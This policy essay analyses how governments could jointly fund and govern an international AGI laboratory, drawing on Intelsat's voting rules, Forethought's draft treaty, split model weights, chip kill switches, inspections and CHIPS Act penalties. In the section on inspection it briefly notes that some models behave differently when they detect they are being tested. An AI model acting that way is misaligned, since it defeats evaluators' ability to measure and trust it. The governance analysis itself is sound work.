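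His model looks better than it otherwise would because he compares it with a project that belongs to one country. By the same formula, a coalition with 10 per cent of the world's people would score 0.90, which is as good as or better than his estimate for shares. Shares may also carry very unequal votes. In his example, some shares have one vote and others, perhaps for founders, have 1,000. With ownership capped at 20 per cent per country, investors from five countries could own the whole company.

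Foreign shareholders would also have little protection against the host government. Bostrom proposes putting some of the data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. That might deter nationalisation, but probably not another order like the one against Anthropic, after which foreign owners would keep their dividends but lose the technology. Bostrom's model is a plausible way to share profits and is close to what already exists, but it gives outsiders little control over what the host does with AGI.

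### Whether inspectors should come first

Governments could also set up an inspection agency first and the joint laboratory later. Belfield describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would promote research and check that countries follow common safety rules. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, and later oversee the joint project and everyone who holds its models.

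There is a good case for this order because inspectors cost far less than a frontier cluster and could check companies and national projects as well as the joint one. Before paying for a laboratory that might do forbidden work, governments would also learn whether they can detect such work. Once they have spent €30 billion on the laboratory, they will be reluctant to accept that it has broken the rules.

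Supporters of a laboratory answer that there is too little time to build an inspection system. Belfield himself says the international system for nuclear energy took decades to build. Hausenloy and colleagues add that inspecting finished models is not enough, because a model might acquire dangerous abilities during training. An inspection agency also has less to offer countries deciding whether to join than a laboratory, which can give them access to its models. To give countries a reason to join, Belfield would let only those that pass inspection import the best chips, but this relies on the few countries that control the supply.

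A small group of governments could begin inspections without waiting for a worldwide agency. They could hire inspectors in the first year, let them practise on the members' existing supercomputers, and release the money for a large cluster only when the inspections work. This would delay the laboratory by months rather than decades.

### What governments have paid for so far

By December 2026 governments had not built any of the six designs. In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Most of the joint European money has gone into computers instead. EU countries share supercomputers through the EuroHPC programme, which the UK joined in 2024. One of them, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips.

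The EU also funds "AI Factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to such machines. Petropoulos and colleagues criticize the factories for lacking a common research strategy and a governance structure designed for very capable AI. The EU caps its investment in each factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips of 2024. It also plans much larger "gigafactories". In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five of these, each with more than 100,000 chips by 2027, and put the EU's total commitments at over €20 billion.

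That approaches what Juijn and colleagues wanted to spend on hardware, but it funds shared computers rather than a shared laboratory. If a company trains a model on one of these computers and keeps the model for itself, the governments do not jointly hold it. Joint work on models has been much smaller. Sixteen EU countries are developing language models together on less than €100 million, which Juijn and colleagues consider far too little to compete.

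Among the mid-sized powers, Canada and Germany have gone furthest by jointly funding LawZero. Their funding is less than 1 per cent of the budget for a European CERN for AI. But two governments and an existing laboratory could agree quickly, and they can add members later, much as Brundage recommends.

A third government that wants to join should negotiate over the exclusions before it pays anything, because it will have much less to bargain with afterward. Canada and Germany will want its money and perhaps its compute, so it could ask them to publish the current terms and to rule out uses that would harm countries outside the group.

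## Setting votes and vetoes so that no government controls the project

Two funders who pay about the same amount, as Canada and Germany do for LawZero, can simply require that both agree to any change in the terms. This gets harder as more governments join. If ten governments must all agree, any one can delay a routine purchase of chips. If a majority is enough, a few large members can vote to remove the exclusions that persuaded the small ones to join. A larger project needs a voting rule that lets work proceed without giving one government control.

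The satellite organisation Intelsat is a useful precedent because its most powerful member accepted limits on its own votes.

### What Intelsat's allies could block

The United States could have built a satellite network without allies. It had the rockets and a large technical lead, and COMSAT, the company it created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors. But it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the space race and gain influence in developing countries, and a shared system, Intelsat, served both aims better. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this history and recommends Intelsat as a model for AI.

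Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives slightly lower figures, 60.1 and 50.5 per cent, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100 per cent only if the American share is 61.

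Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass or block them alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, launches and contracts above $500,000, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan started with 8.5 per cent between them and the Europeans with 30.5. Even if all three non-European members supported it, the United States still needed four points from Europe. Britain, France or Germany could each supply them alone, so the Europeans could block a major decision only if nearly all of them refused.

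For the first satellites, even that veto was temporary. If the members had not agreed within 60 days on the type of satellite, or on a budget item, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, almost certainly by design. Their votes could therefore meet the lower requirement without Europe's, so Europe could only delay the first system.

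New members weakened the Europeans further, because the 12.5 per cent could come from any other members. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the 12.5 per cent the United States needed. A drafter who wants to protect particular members should therefore check how a voting threshold would work after more members join.

According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously in practice. The thresholds probably mattered more in the bargaining before a vote than in the vote itself.

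### The cap of 1973

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The 1964 treaty required the members to negotiate permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by January 1970 but did not do so until February 1973.

United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new rules. No member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess went in equal parts to the other board members, which helped the small ones most. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

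- at least four board members with two thirds of the votes supported it
- all the board members except three supported it, however few votes they had

The United States could no longer pass anything important alone. With 40 per cent of the vote, it could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds, but they could then use the second route, which the United States could block only if three other board members voted with it.

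The permanent treaty also created an assembly in which every country had one vote. Intelsat could not provide specialised services for military purposes, and it needed the assembly's authorisation to provide them for other purposes. The members that used the system most therefore could not use their larger votes to approve such a service over everyone else's objections. A purpose clause for AI could likewise let a body whose members have equal votes decide doubtful cases.

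The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat only after it had won the argument about which type of satellite to use and Intelsat had covered the world. Its allies could accept that delay with satellites, but it makes Intelsat a less encouraging precedent for AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. A country that controlled the project at that point would have little reason to renegotiate.

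The 1964 terms also stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so delay helped whoever the old terms favoured. It would be safer to write the later cap into the first treaty and set a date for it to take effect automatically.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought turned the precedent into a detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Forethought describes it as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the proposal includes a draft treaty, so readers can check what the rules would do.

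The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models elsewhere.

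Members would invest in the project and own it in these proportions:

- the United States, 52 per cent
- the other eight founders together, 15 per cent
- all countries in good standing, 10 per cent, half of it in equal parts and half by population
- later buyers, including companies, 23 per cent, which the project would sell in stages

Companies and individuals would share the profits but have no vote. The voting weights would stay fixed, unlike Intelsat's shares, which changed with use. Forethought worries that a country could otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Basing votes on use would create a similar problem, because the government that ran the most copies of the model would gain the most votes.

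A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not train very large models without permission and did not attack members. In return it would get cheap access to some models, part of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within their own borders, including domestic opponents. This promise is closer to what Bengio asked for in 2023 than anything in the six rival designs.

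But the draft treaty lists the promise among the benefits of good standing, and the members vote on who has that status. A country that lost its standing would apparently lose the promise. The safety of people at risk of persecution should not depend on whether their government trained too large a model, so the drafters should move the promise to the members' general obligations.

### Counting the votes

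Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. These include the model specification, the choice of company, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights and amendments to the treaty.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need 14.67 more percentage points to reach two thirds, which would seriously limit its power. It would have to win almost all of the other founders' 15 points or seek votes from countries that joined later.

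However, not every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only the other 77 per cent would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, which is more than two thirds. The same would be true on the first day, before the project had sold any of the later shares.

| Who can vote | Points that count | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
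|---|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder | 100 | 52.0% | 14.67 points |
| Countries, which have bought 5 of the 23 points | 82 | 63.4% | 2.67 points |
| Countries, which have bought none of the 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| The founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States falls below two thirds once other countries buy more than one of the 23 points, but it would then need only a few votes from others to reach that threshold. In the second row, the votes of two average founders would be enough.

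The last row is there because the board would seat only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. Very few countries could reach that threshold through the 10 per cent set aside for those in good standing. If some 190 countries divide half of it equally, each gets less than 0.03 per cent, and only India and China are populous enough to get near 1 per cent from the other half. The proposal does not explain how countries without a seat would vote, and if they couldn't, their shares would give them money but no influence.

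In its main text, Forethought addresses this problem by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Any four founders could block a decision, and New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Germany's. The United States would have to persuade five others, however many shares it had.

The draft treaty omits this requirement, so decisions need only two thirds of the votes. The omission may just be an oversight in an informal appendix, but under that wording a United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could rewrite the specification, remove another country's good standing or amend the treaty without any other country's support. The requirement is the most important check on the largest member, and because it is only one line long, negotiators could easily leave it out.

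### What a supermajority does not protect

A two-thirds rule favours whatever happens when a vote fails. If too few members vote to deploy a model, it stays in the laboratory, which is usually the safe result. But the rule also lets a member escape punishment for a breach when fewer than two-thirds vote to impose it.

The draft treaty nevertheless makes enforcement a major decision. If all shares are counted, the other members hold 48 per cent, so they could never reach the two thirds needed to act against the United States. Requiring the founders' agreement as well would make such action even harder. The members could fix this by barring an accused government from voting on its own case and requiring two thirds of the remaining votes.

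The decisions that need only a simple majority would presumably include the project's budget, the appointment of its director and the division of compute. It is unclear whether letting an American intelligence agency use an unreleased model would count as deployment. If it doesn't, the United States could approve it alone, even though Forethought itself identifies exclusive access to an unreleased model as a route to a coup. Access before release should be on the list of major decisions, as should the choice of auditors.

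Other organisations have tried different rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, describes several:

- The International Monetary Fund needs 85 per cent of the votes to amend its rules, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment alone.
- In ITER, the nuclear fusion project, the European Union has far more votes than any other member, but the budget and the choice of director need unanimity.
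- The International Seabed Authority divides the members of its council into groups with different interests. An important decision needs two thirds of the council and a majority in every group.

The Seabed Authority's rule would suit an AI project because it protects members according to what they stand to lose. One group could contain the countries with the data centres, another the chip suppliers, and a third the countries that mainly expect to buy AI. The hosts and suppliers could not then outvote the buyers on a contract that locks the buyers in.

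It would make the United States less likely to join. According to Forethought, the Authority's refusal to accept weighted voting kept the United States out. Forethought defends the 52 per cent on similar grounds, arguing that the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely. That is a fair reason to prefer a weak agreement to none. But the United States accepted a 40 per cent cap at Intelsat, and it depends on allies for AI chips far more than it did for satellites. The allies would have their best chance of securing a similar cap before they commit their money and factories, especially if they form a coalition first, as the Europeans did.

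A 40 per cent cap would still leave one country with a veto under a two-thirds rule. To prevent that, the cap would have to be no higher than a third, or the treaty would need a second way to pass decisions, like Intelsat's.

Governments could also make dangerous steps hard to approve and easy to stop. The draft purpose clause already requires every funder to sign any change. They could add a rule that lets any two members suspend a new use of a model for 60 days while inspectors examine it. A 60-day delay was a poor substitute for a veto at Intelsat, but here it could give inspectors enough time to find out what a ministry was doing.

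### A host that ignores the vote

Any host government that lost a vote could still send troops into the data centres and use the model. Forethought would put half the computing in the United States and names an American seizure as the danger to guard against.

Its main text proposes two defences, both missing from the draft treaty. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

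### How split weights would work

The easiest way to split a model is to encrypt the weights and divide the key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. The project draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. It gives the first government the line's height after one step (10), the second the height after two steps (13), and the third the height after three (16). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One government alone can't, because lines with every possible starting height pass through its point.

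If the key required six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. The real calculation uses very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key. The governments would also have to generate the key jointly, because anyone who created it for them could keep a copy.

Under this rule the United States could not unlock the model alone, but six of the other eight founders could unlock it without the United States. If they had an encrypted copy and the other half of the computers, they could carry on after a seizure. That prospect might deter a host more than losing the model would, because the host would face rivals with the same AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives a more ordinary reason for running a model in several countries, which is that users get faster answers.

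The scheme protects a stored model much better than a running one. A chip needs the weights unencrypted to run the model, so a project that serves customers all day has to keep unlocking them. A host that controls the building could try to copy them from the machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model during training and release it only with permission, possibly from several parties at once. It warns that this can delay deployment but does not prevent insiders from misusing the model afterwards.

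A small trial shows that joint control can work between parties that cooperate. The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's operators. The institute never saw the weights, and Anthropic never saw the institute's biology questions. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the test took less than two hours once set up, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). However, neither side was trying to break into the machine, as a government that had seized it would.

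A host with the training data, the code and the engineers could train the model again on the computers it had taken, even without the weights. Smaller members would struggle to continue without the host if they held only unreadable pieces of the model and the expertise stayed in one country, so they should have their own staff in the training teams. Intelsat shared its technology by letting members freely use the inventions from its contracts to build equipment for the system.

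### How far the switches help

Forethought does not specify whether one government could shut everything down or whether several would have to act together. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 2 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of using its switch by mistake or as blackmail. If one switch is enough, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 17 per cent a year. If two are needed, it falls to 1.3 per cent, and two worried allies could still stop a host government. Requiring six would almost eliminate wrongful shutdowns but make a real emergency much harder to handle.

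The switches also have to work when someone wants to disable them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for agreements on AI, four of which include kill switches. They consider a complete shutdown reliable when all the chips are in monitored buildings, because the operator can cut the power at a single point. But they assess only the technology, not disputes over sovereignty. A host that decides to break the agreement can expel the inspectors and put its own operator in charge of the power supply.

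Remote signals have a similar weakness, because the host can unplug the data centre from the internet. It would be better for the chips to stop unless they regularly received a new licence. If several governments had to sign each licence and it lasted seven days, a host that seized the building could use the chips for at most a week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with thousands of tiny locks spread across each chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022.

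Nobody has built a working version of such chip-level controls. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that versions able to resist a determined adversary may be hard to design. When the adversary is a state, Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it, much as nuclear inspectors use seals. Such hardware would warn the other members of a seizure, but they would still have to respond.

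Their strongest response might be to withhold chips and the machines that make them. This would hurt a host that still needed more computers far more than one that already had enough to run its AGI.

The United States might not let eight other governments switch off data centres on its soil. Lukas Finnveden suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only those. The allies would then have to own a good part of the chips inside the United States. Otherwise, the United States could seize the project and keep the computers on its soil intact.

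## Checking the recipient's compliance and penalising breaches

Once the governments have voted on which uses to allow, someone has to check whether the laboratory complies and act if it doesn't. Breaches by the governments themselves are a separate problem. The United States has set terms for recovering subsidies from chipmakers, and South Korea has removed teams from its national AI programme. In both cases, a lot depended on how carefully officials had defined the rules before funding began.

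### Duties an inspector can measure

The draft purpose clause forbids the laboratory from building a system that helps choose whom to attack. An inspector can't check this directly, but she can check whether the laboratory has kept a list of every large training run, with its purpose and data, and whether it reported each contract with an army or police force within 30 days. A run missing from the list is itself a breach, so the funder does not have to prove what the run was for.

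The US CHIPS Act shows how exact such a duty can be. For ten years after the award, a recipient may not materially expand its chip manufacturing in China or other "countries of concern". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from NIST, the standards agency that administers the awards, defines material expansion of an existing factory as adding space or production lines that raise capacity by more than 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for older types of chip. The agreement records the starting capacity, measured in wafers started per year. Under the 5 per cent limit, a factory that starts 200,000 wafers a year (an invented figure) could add capacity for 10,000 more.

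The rule has a gap because it counts only growth from new space or production lines. A company that made 20 per cent more wafers on its existing lines would apparently not breach it.

Companies told the government that factories often run below their designed capacity, so the starting figure, "current capacity", could mean two quite different numbers. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the final rule, left the baseline to be set in each agreement. An AI agreement needs baselines too, such as the model's score on a target-recognition test on the day of signing.

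Deadlines are even easier to check, because this only requires comparing dates. According to National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison*, a university that makes an invention with American federal money has to tell the funding agency within two months of the inventor's written report, and decide whether to keep the title within two years of telling the agency.

### What inspectors can find out

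**Spending audits** show where the public money went. They can uncover a payment to the director's relative or an invoice for labelled pictures of tanks. By August 2026, the US Commerce Department had paid chipmakers $13.1 billion. That month, its inspector general opened an audit of whether recipients had spent the money as required (announced in Commerce OIG's *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (2026)).

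Auditors who see only the grant account will miss anything the laboratory pays for with other money. The National Law Review article advises companies to develop their key inventions with private funds first, so that the government gets no rights in them. This is legal and sensible, but a laboratory could also use private funds to pay for forbidden work. The draft clause covers work paid for with other money while the funding lasts, so the auditors need to see all of the laboratory's accounts.

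**Compute records** are harder to get round. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its log lists 5.8 million hours of declared work and 400,000 of repairs and idle time. A million chip-hours are missing. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, the missing hours are enough for 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar anyone outside their consortium from using that much to train an entire model. The inspector can check the log against the electricity meter, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

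The records show much less about what the chips were doing. Training a finished model a little further on drone footage might take 2,000 chip-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the month's total, and nobody would notice. The laboratory could also rent chips elsewhere through another company.

**Access to the model** lets testers measure what it can do. They might give it satellite pictures and ask it to find air-defence batteries. A good score alone proves little, since a model that has become better at reading images in general will also find more batteries. But if it has improved on its baseline at finding batteries and not at finding barns or buses, somebody has probably trained it to find batteries. Testers can't examine a version that the laboratory keeps on another server, though, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

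Testers may also be too lenient with the laboratory. *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, by CFG, the think tank behind the European CERN for AI proposal, points out that an outside evaluator with voluntary access has a reason to be less strict, because it wants to keep that access. A funding agreement can fix much of this if the funders choose and pay the testers and the laboratory has no right to refuse them.

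**Staff** know things that no log contains, such as why the director wanted a particular dataset. They need a way to report breaches to the inspectors without going through their managers, and the agreement should cancel any confidentiality term that forbids this. A breach is more likely to be reported if more employees know about it. If ten know and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. With two employees, it is 19 per cent. If AI systems did the work, there may be nobody to report the breach. In a laboratory as small as LawZero, management could probably also guess who had reported it.

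**Hardware-based verification** would build the inspection into the chips. CFG hopes such chips would let authorities check each other's compute use and detect large training runs, even abroad. Like the chip-level shutdown controls, this is probably years away, so an agreement signed now should not rely on it. CFG concedes that a cautious buyer might reject the chips on privacy or security grounds. It also lists as an economic benefit that the leading supplier could gain a "globally controlling position" in part of the chip market. That is a reason to want several suppliers, since the project is supposed to limit the concentration of power.

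None of these methods would reliably detect the 2,000 hours of drone footage on its own, but an inspector who saw the invoice for it, the odd test score and an engineer's message in the same month would have a fairly strong case.

### Inspecting a secret laboratory

Inspection conflicts with the secrecy Bengio wants for his laboratories, because every inspector is one more person who might leak information. An inspector from a member government might also give her own intelligence agency what she learns about breaking into computers. But without inspections, the funders have only the director's word that the laboratory is obeying the terms.

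The conflict is smaller than it looks, because many of the duties concern information that would not help an attacker much. An inspector can read the customer list, the contracts and the compute totals without seeing any code. Training data and models are more sensitive. For those, the agreement could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers if it makes every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. Inspectors could read sensitive files on the premises but take nothing away. The secure enclave that the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried would let inspectors test a model without holding its weights.

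The public could still learn how many inspections took place, which duties the laboratory had breached and what penalty followed. If a breach involved an unrepaired security flaw, the inspectors could publish the details later.

Security clearances are an easily overlooked weakness in inspections. If the host government decides who gets one, it can keep out any inspector it considers too inquisitive. Each funder should therefore clear its own inspectors, and the others should accept them, with only a few objections allowed. Sending two inspectors from different countries on every visit also helps.

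Some of the loss is unavoidable. Any physicist can read CERN's results, but people outside a secret AI laboratory would have to trust a few inspectors.

### Why South Korea removed Naver

South Korea's science ministry picked five national AI teams from 15 candidates and planned to narrow them to two. At the first review, in January 2026, it scored the teams out of 100, with up to 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user feedback. Most people expected the ministry to eliminate one team, but it eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

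Of NC AI and Naver Cloud, only Naver Cloud had broken a rule. NC AI lost the competition because its scores were too low. Naver Cloud's scores put it among the four that passed, according to the Korean news site VentureSquare, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. The model's vision encoder, which turns pictures into signals the rest of the model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model.

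This was easy to find out because Naver had described the encoder in its own technical report. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that teams could use open-source designs but had to wipe the weights and train again on their own data. Naver replied that the encoder was a minor part of the model and that the company had one of its own. Some AI researchers defended Naver, saying that reusing such parts is standard practice, and others asked whether an American encoder would have caused the same fuss (The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule*).

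The ministry can fairly reply that its guidelines gave examples and that, as far as Ryu knew, Naver had never asked. But Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that, after the review, the ministry also promised to consult experts and write more detailed guidance on what "from scratch" means. It would have been better to do that before removing anyone.

An agreement can prevent this sort of dispute by requiring the laboratory to ask first and the funder to answer by a fixed date. The CHIPS rule partly does this by requiring a company to notify the commerce secretary of a planned expansion in a country of concern, even if the company believes an exception applies.

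### Choosing a penalty

**Staged payment** is the simplest form of pressure, because the funder only has to withhold money it has not yet paid. The Commerce Department ties its CHIPS awards to milestones and by August 2026 had paid about 42 per cent of the $31.5 billion it had allocated, which left $18.4 billion to withhold. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs*, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that recipients had met every required deliverable on schedule. But the department had revised the terms for 14 of the 24 companies, and some projects were behind their original timelines. Staged payment is harder to use with an AI laboratory, which needs most of the money early to pay for the training run.

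**Suspension** stops payments while inspectors investigate. It is quick and reversible, so a funder is more likely to use it than a harsher penalty. It is also easy to abuse. The Korean guidelines let the ministry reduce or suspend support depending on the state of its budget, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. A less scrupulous ministry could use such a term to punish a team without accusing it of anything. Drafters should list the grounds for suspension and have each suspension lapse after, say, 60 days unless the funder has found a breach.

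**Clawback** recovers money the recipient has already received. Besides the limit on expansion, the CHIPS Act has a "technology clawback", which applies if a recipient knowingly does joint research with certain foreign entities, or licenses technology to them, in fields that raise national-security concerns. The department can recover the entire award for a breach of either rule. It can also act when a company under the same control does the forbidden research, which stops the recipient from moving the work to a sister company. According to NIST's web page, the department will recover the full amount after a breach of the technology rule, but under the rule itself, which takes precedence, it may recover up to that amount.

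These terms are useful to copy, although their purpose is to keep American money from helping China's chip industry, which is closer to what Bengio wanted to exclude than to what he wanted to protect. They also last only as long as the funder wants to keep them. In the Intel share deal, for example, the government gave up some of its other recovery rights.

Clawback is poorly suited to nonprofits. A nonprofit will have spent most of the grant on salaries and computing time, so demanding full repayment would force it to close, and the funders would lose the laboratory they had paid for.

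**Withdrawing compute** costs the funder almost nothing, because another team can use the same chips. When the Korean ministry removed Naver and NC AI, it let the three remaining teams start the next phase at once so that its leased chips would not sit idle. The penalty works best against a laboratory that can't afford to rent chips elsewhere.

**Exclusion from later funding** can frighten even rich institutions. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities, reportedly including Harvard and MIT, to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing research money. A representative of the universities worried that the Pentagon would punish them for partnerships that began before it listed the foreign partners as a risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*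 (2026). The CHIPS rule is fairer on this point because it exempts joint research already under way if the agreement records it.

Exclusion had little effect on Naver. After the January review, the ministry opened an extra place and let the teams it had removed apply for it, but Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all said they were not considering it. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports a common view in the industry that the benefits of trying again were small compared with the risks.

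### Forced licensing

A funder can also make the recipient share its inventions. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an American agency can require a recipient to license a federally funded invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the recipient refuses. Lawyers call this power a "march-in right".

Agencies had never used their march-in rights when GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) appeared in February. They had received about a dozen requests to do so and declined them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year and was partly developed through research at the University of California. The health department answered that the drug was widely available and that the proceedings would take too long to be an effective way of lowering the price before the patents expired. No court has interpreted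 these rights. People GAO interviewed still value them as leverage, which is plausible, but the threat must have lost some of its force after more than 40 years without being carried out.

The present administration may be about to restore it. In August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard that he was starting a march-in process covering its federally funded patents. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the law firm Jones Day interprets the letter as a sign that the government will use the threat of march-in as leverage for purposes other than drug prices. *US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate* (Robertson, 2026) reported in March that the Commerce Department was considering using march-in rights for the first time. Harvard was in a wider conflict with the administration at the time, so a penalty meant to protect the public can also be used against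 an institution the government dislikes.

March-in rights would do little to enforce a purpose clause. An agency can use them only if the owner is failing to put the invention to use, health or safety needs are unmet, the owner has not met federal requirements for public use, or someone has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. Using the invention for political surveillance is not one of these grounds. The rights also cover only patents, and a laboratory usually protects its weights by keeping them secret.

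Drafters who want forced licensing for AI therefore have to write it into the agreement and specify that it covers the weights, code and training data. They should also limit who can receive the licence. If a laboratory has secretly built a hacking tool, giving a second organisation access to it increases the danger. Forced licensing is better suited to cases where a laboratory refuses to supply a harmless model to customers or countries it had promised to serve.

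### Whether the penalty deters

A laboratory that thinks only about money will obey a term if the chance of detection (*p*) times the loss from the penalty (*L*) is greater than the gain from the breach (*G*), or *pL* > *G*.

Suppose a laboratory could earn $2 billion by secretly adapting its model for a forbidden customer, and has an even chance of getting caught. (These figures are invented.) A $1 billion clawback gives an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so the breach is still profitable. If the laboratory would also lose $5 billion in future support, the expected loss rises to $3 billion and the breach becomes unprofitable. With $6 billion at stake, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to make the expected loss equal the gain.

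| Penalty for a $2 billion gain | Chance that the laboratory suffers it | Loss | Expected loss | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | 50% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Clawback, with certain detection | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Clawback and $5 billion of future support | 50% | $6 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| The same, but the funder acts on only half the breaches it finds | 25% | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
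| Clawback and future support, of which the laboratory expects only $2 billion to arrive | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | No |

Clawback can't deter a breach that is worth more to the laboratory than the award, even if inspection is perfect. Deterrence then depends mostly on the prospect of losing future support, and the laboratory has to believe that support would otherwise come. The Commerce Department cancelled awards that made up $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided for microelectronics research. A recipient that has seen this happen will not treat a promise of money in five years as certain, and will give up less to keep it.

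The loss also has to be measured by what the support is worth to the laboratory. For a loan guarantee, that is only the interest the laboratory saves.

A laboratory doesn't always act as a single, careful decision-maker either. A director who orders a breach may collect a bonus and leave before the inspectors arrive. Banning the director from working for any funded project would at least penalise them personally. The test also doesn't apply to accidents, which call for better procedures more than larger penalties.

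### Why penalties lose their force

The best time to catch a laboratory is before it finishes training. The calculation above assumes that the laboratory keeps the $2 billion gain even if inspectors catch it. If they catch it early enough to stop the work, it loses the gain as well, and the breach pays only when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The $1 billion clawback, which could not deter the breach before however likely detection was, now deters it if the chance of detection is above two thirds.

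Most of the funder's tools are weaker once the model has been trained. The expensive work is done, the laboratory can run the model on far fewer chips than training required, and the model may earn enough to replace the public money. A chip factory is easier to police because it takes years to build, is visible from the road and, unlike a model, can't be copied.

The agreement should therefore schedule the strictest checks before the weights leave the machine that trained them. A funder could also ask for a deposit, which the laboratory would place with a bank before the run and get back after two clean inspections. The funder would then not have to sue to collect a penalty, but a small laboratory would find the deposit difficult to afford.

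Penalties weaken further when the funder needs the recipient. A tax office that runs on the laboratory's model and the minister who opened its building will both ask for the laboratory to get a second chance. Even the Korean ministry, which had five teams, began recruiting a replacement as soon as it had removed two of them. A funder with only one laboratory could hardly remove it. A laboratory that expects to escape the penalty half the time faces half the expected loss, so the effect on deterrence is the same as in the fourth row of the table.

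Funders can reduce this dependence by paying for a second laboratory, which Bengio's network would provide. They can also agree on modest automatic penalties, such as the loss of 5 per cent of next quarter's computing time for each undeclared training run. A small penalty applied every time probably deters breaches more than closure, which everyone knows the funder will avoid.

### Hearing the laboratory's defence

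Naver submitted a defence, but the ministry disregarded it because the evaluation had already started. The ministry did give teams ten days to object to the result. A deadline for evidence is reasonable in a competition, because teams that submitted evidence late would otherwise have an advantage. It makes less sense when a funder accuses a laboratory of a breach, because the laboratory can't respond until it has heard the accusation.

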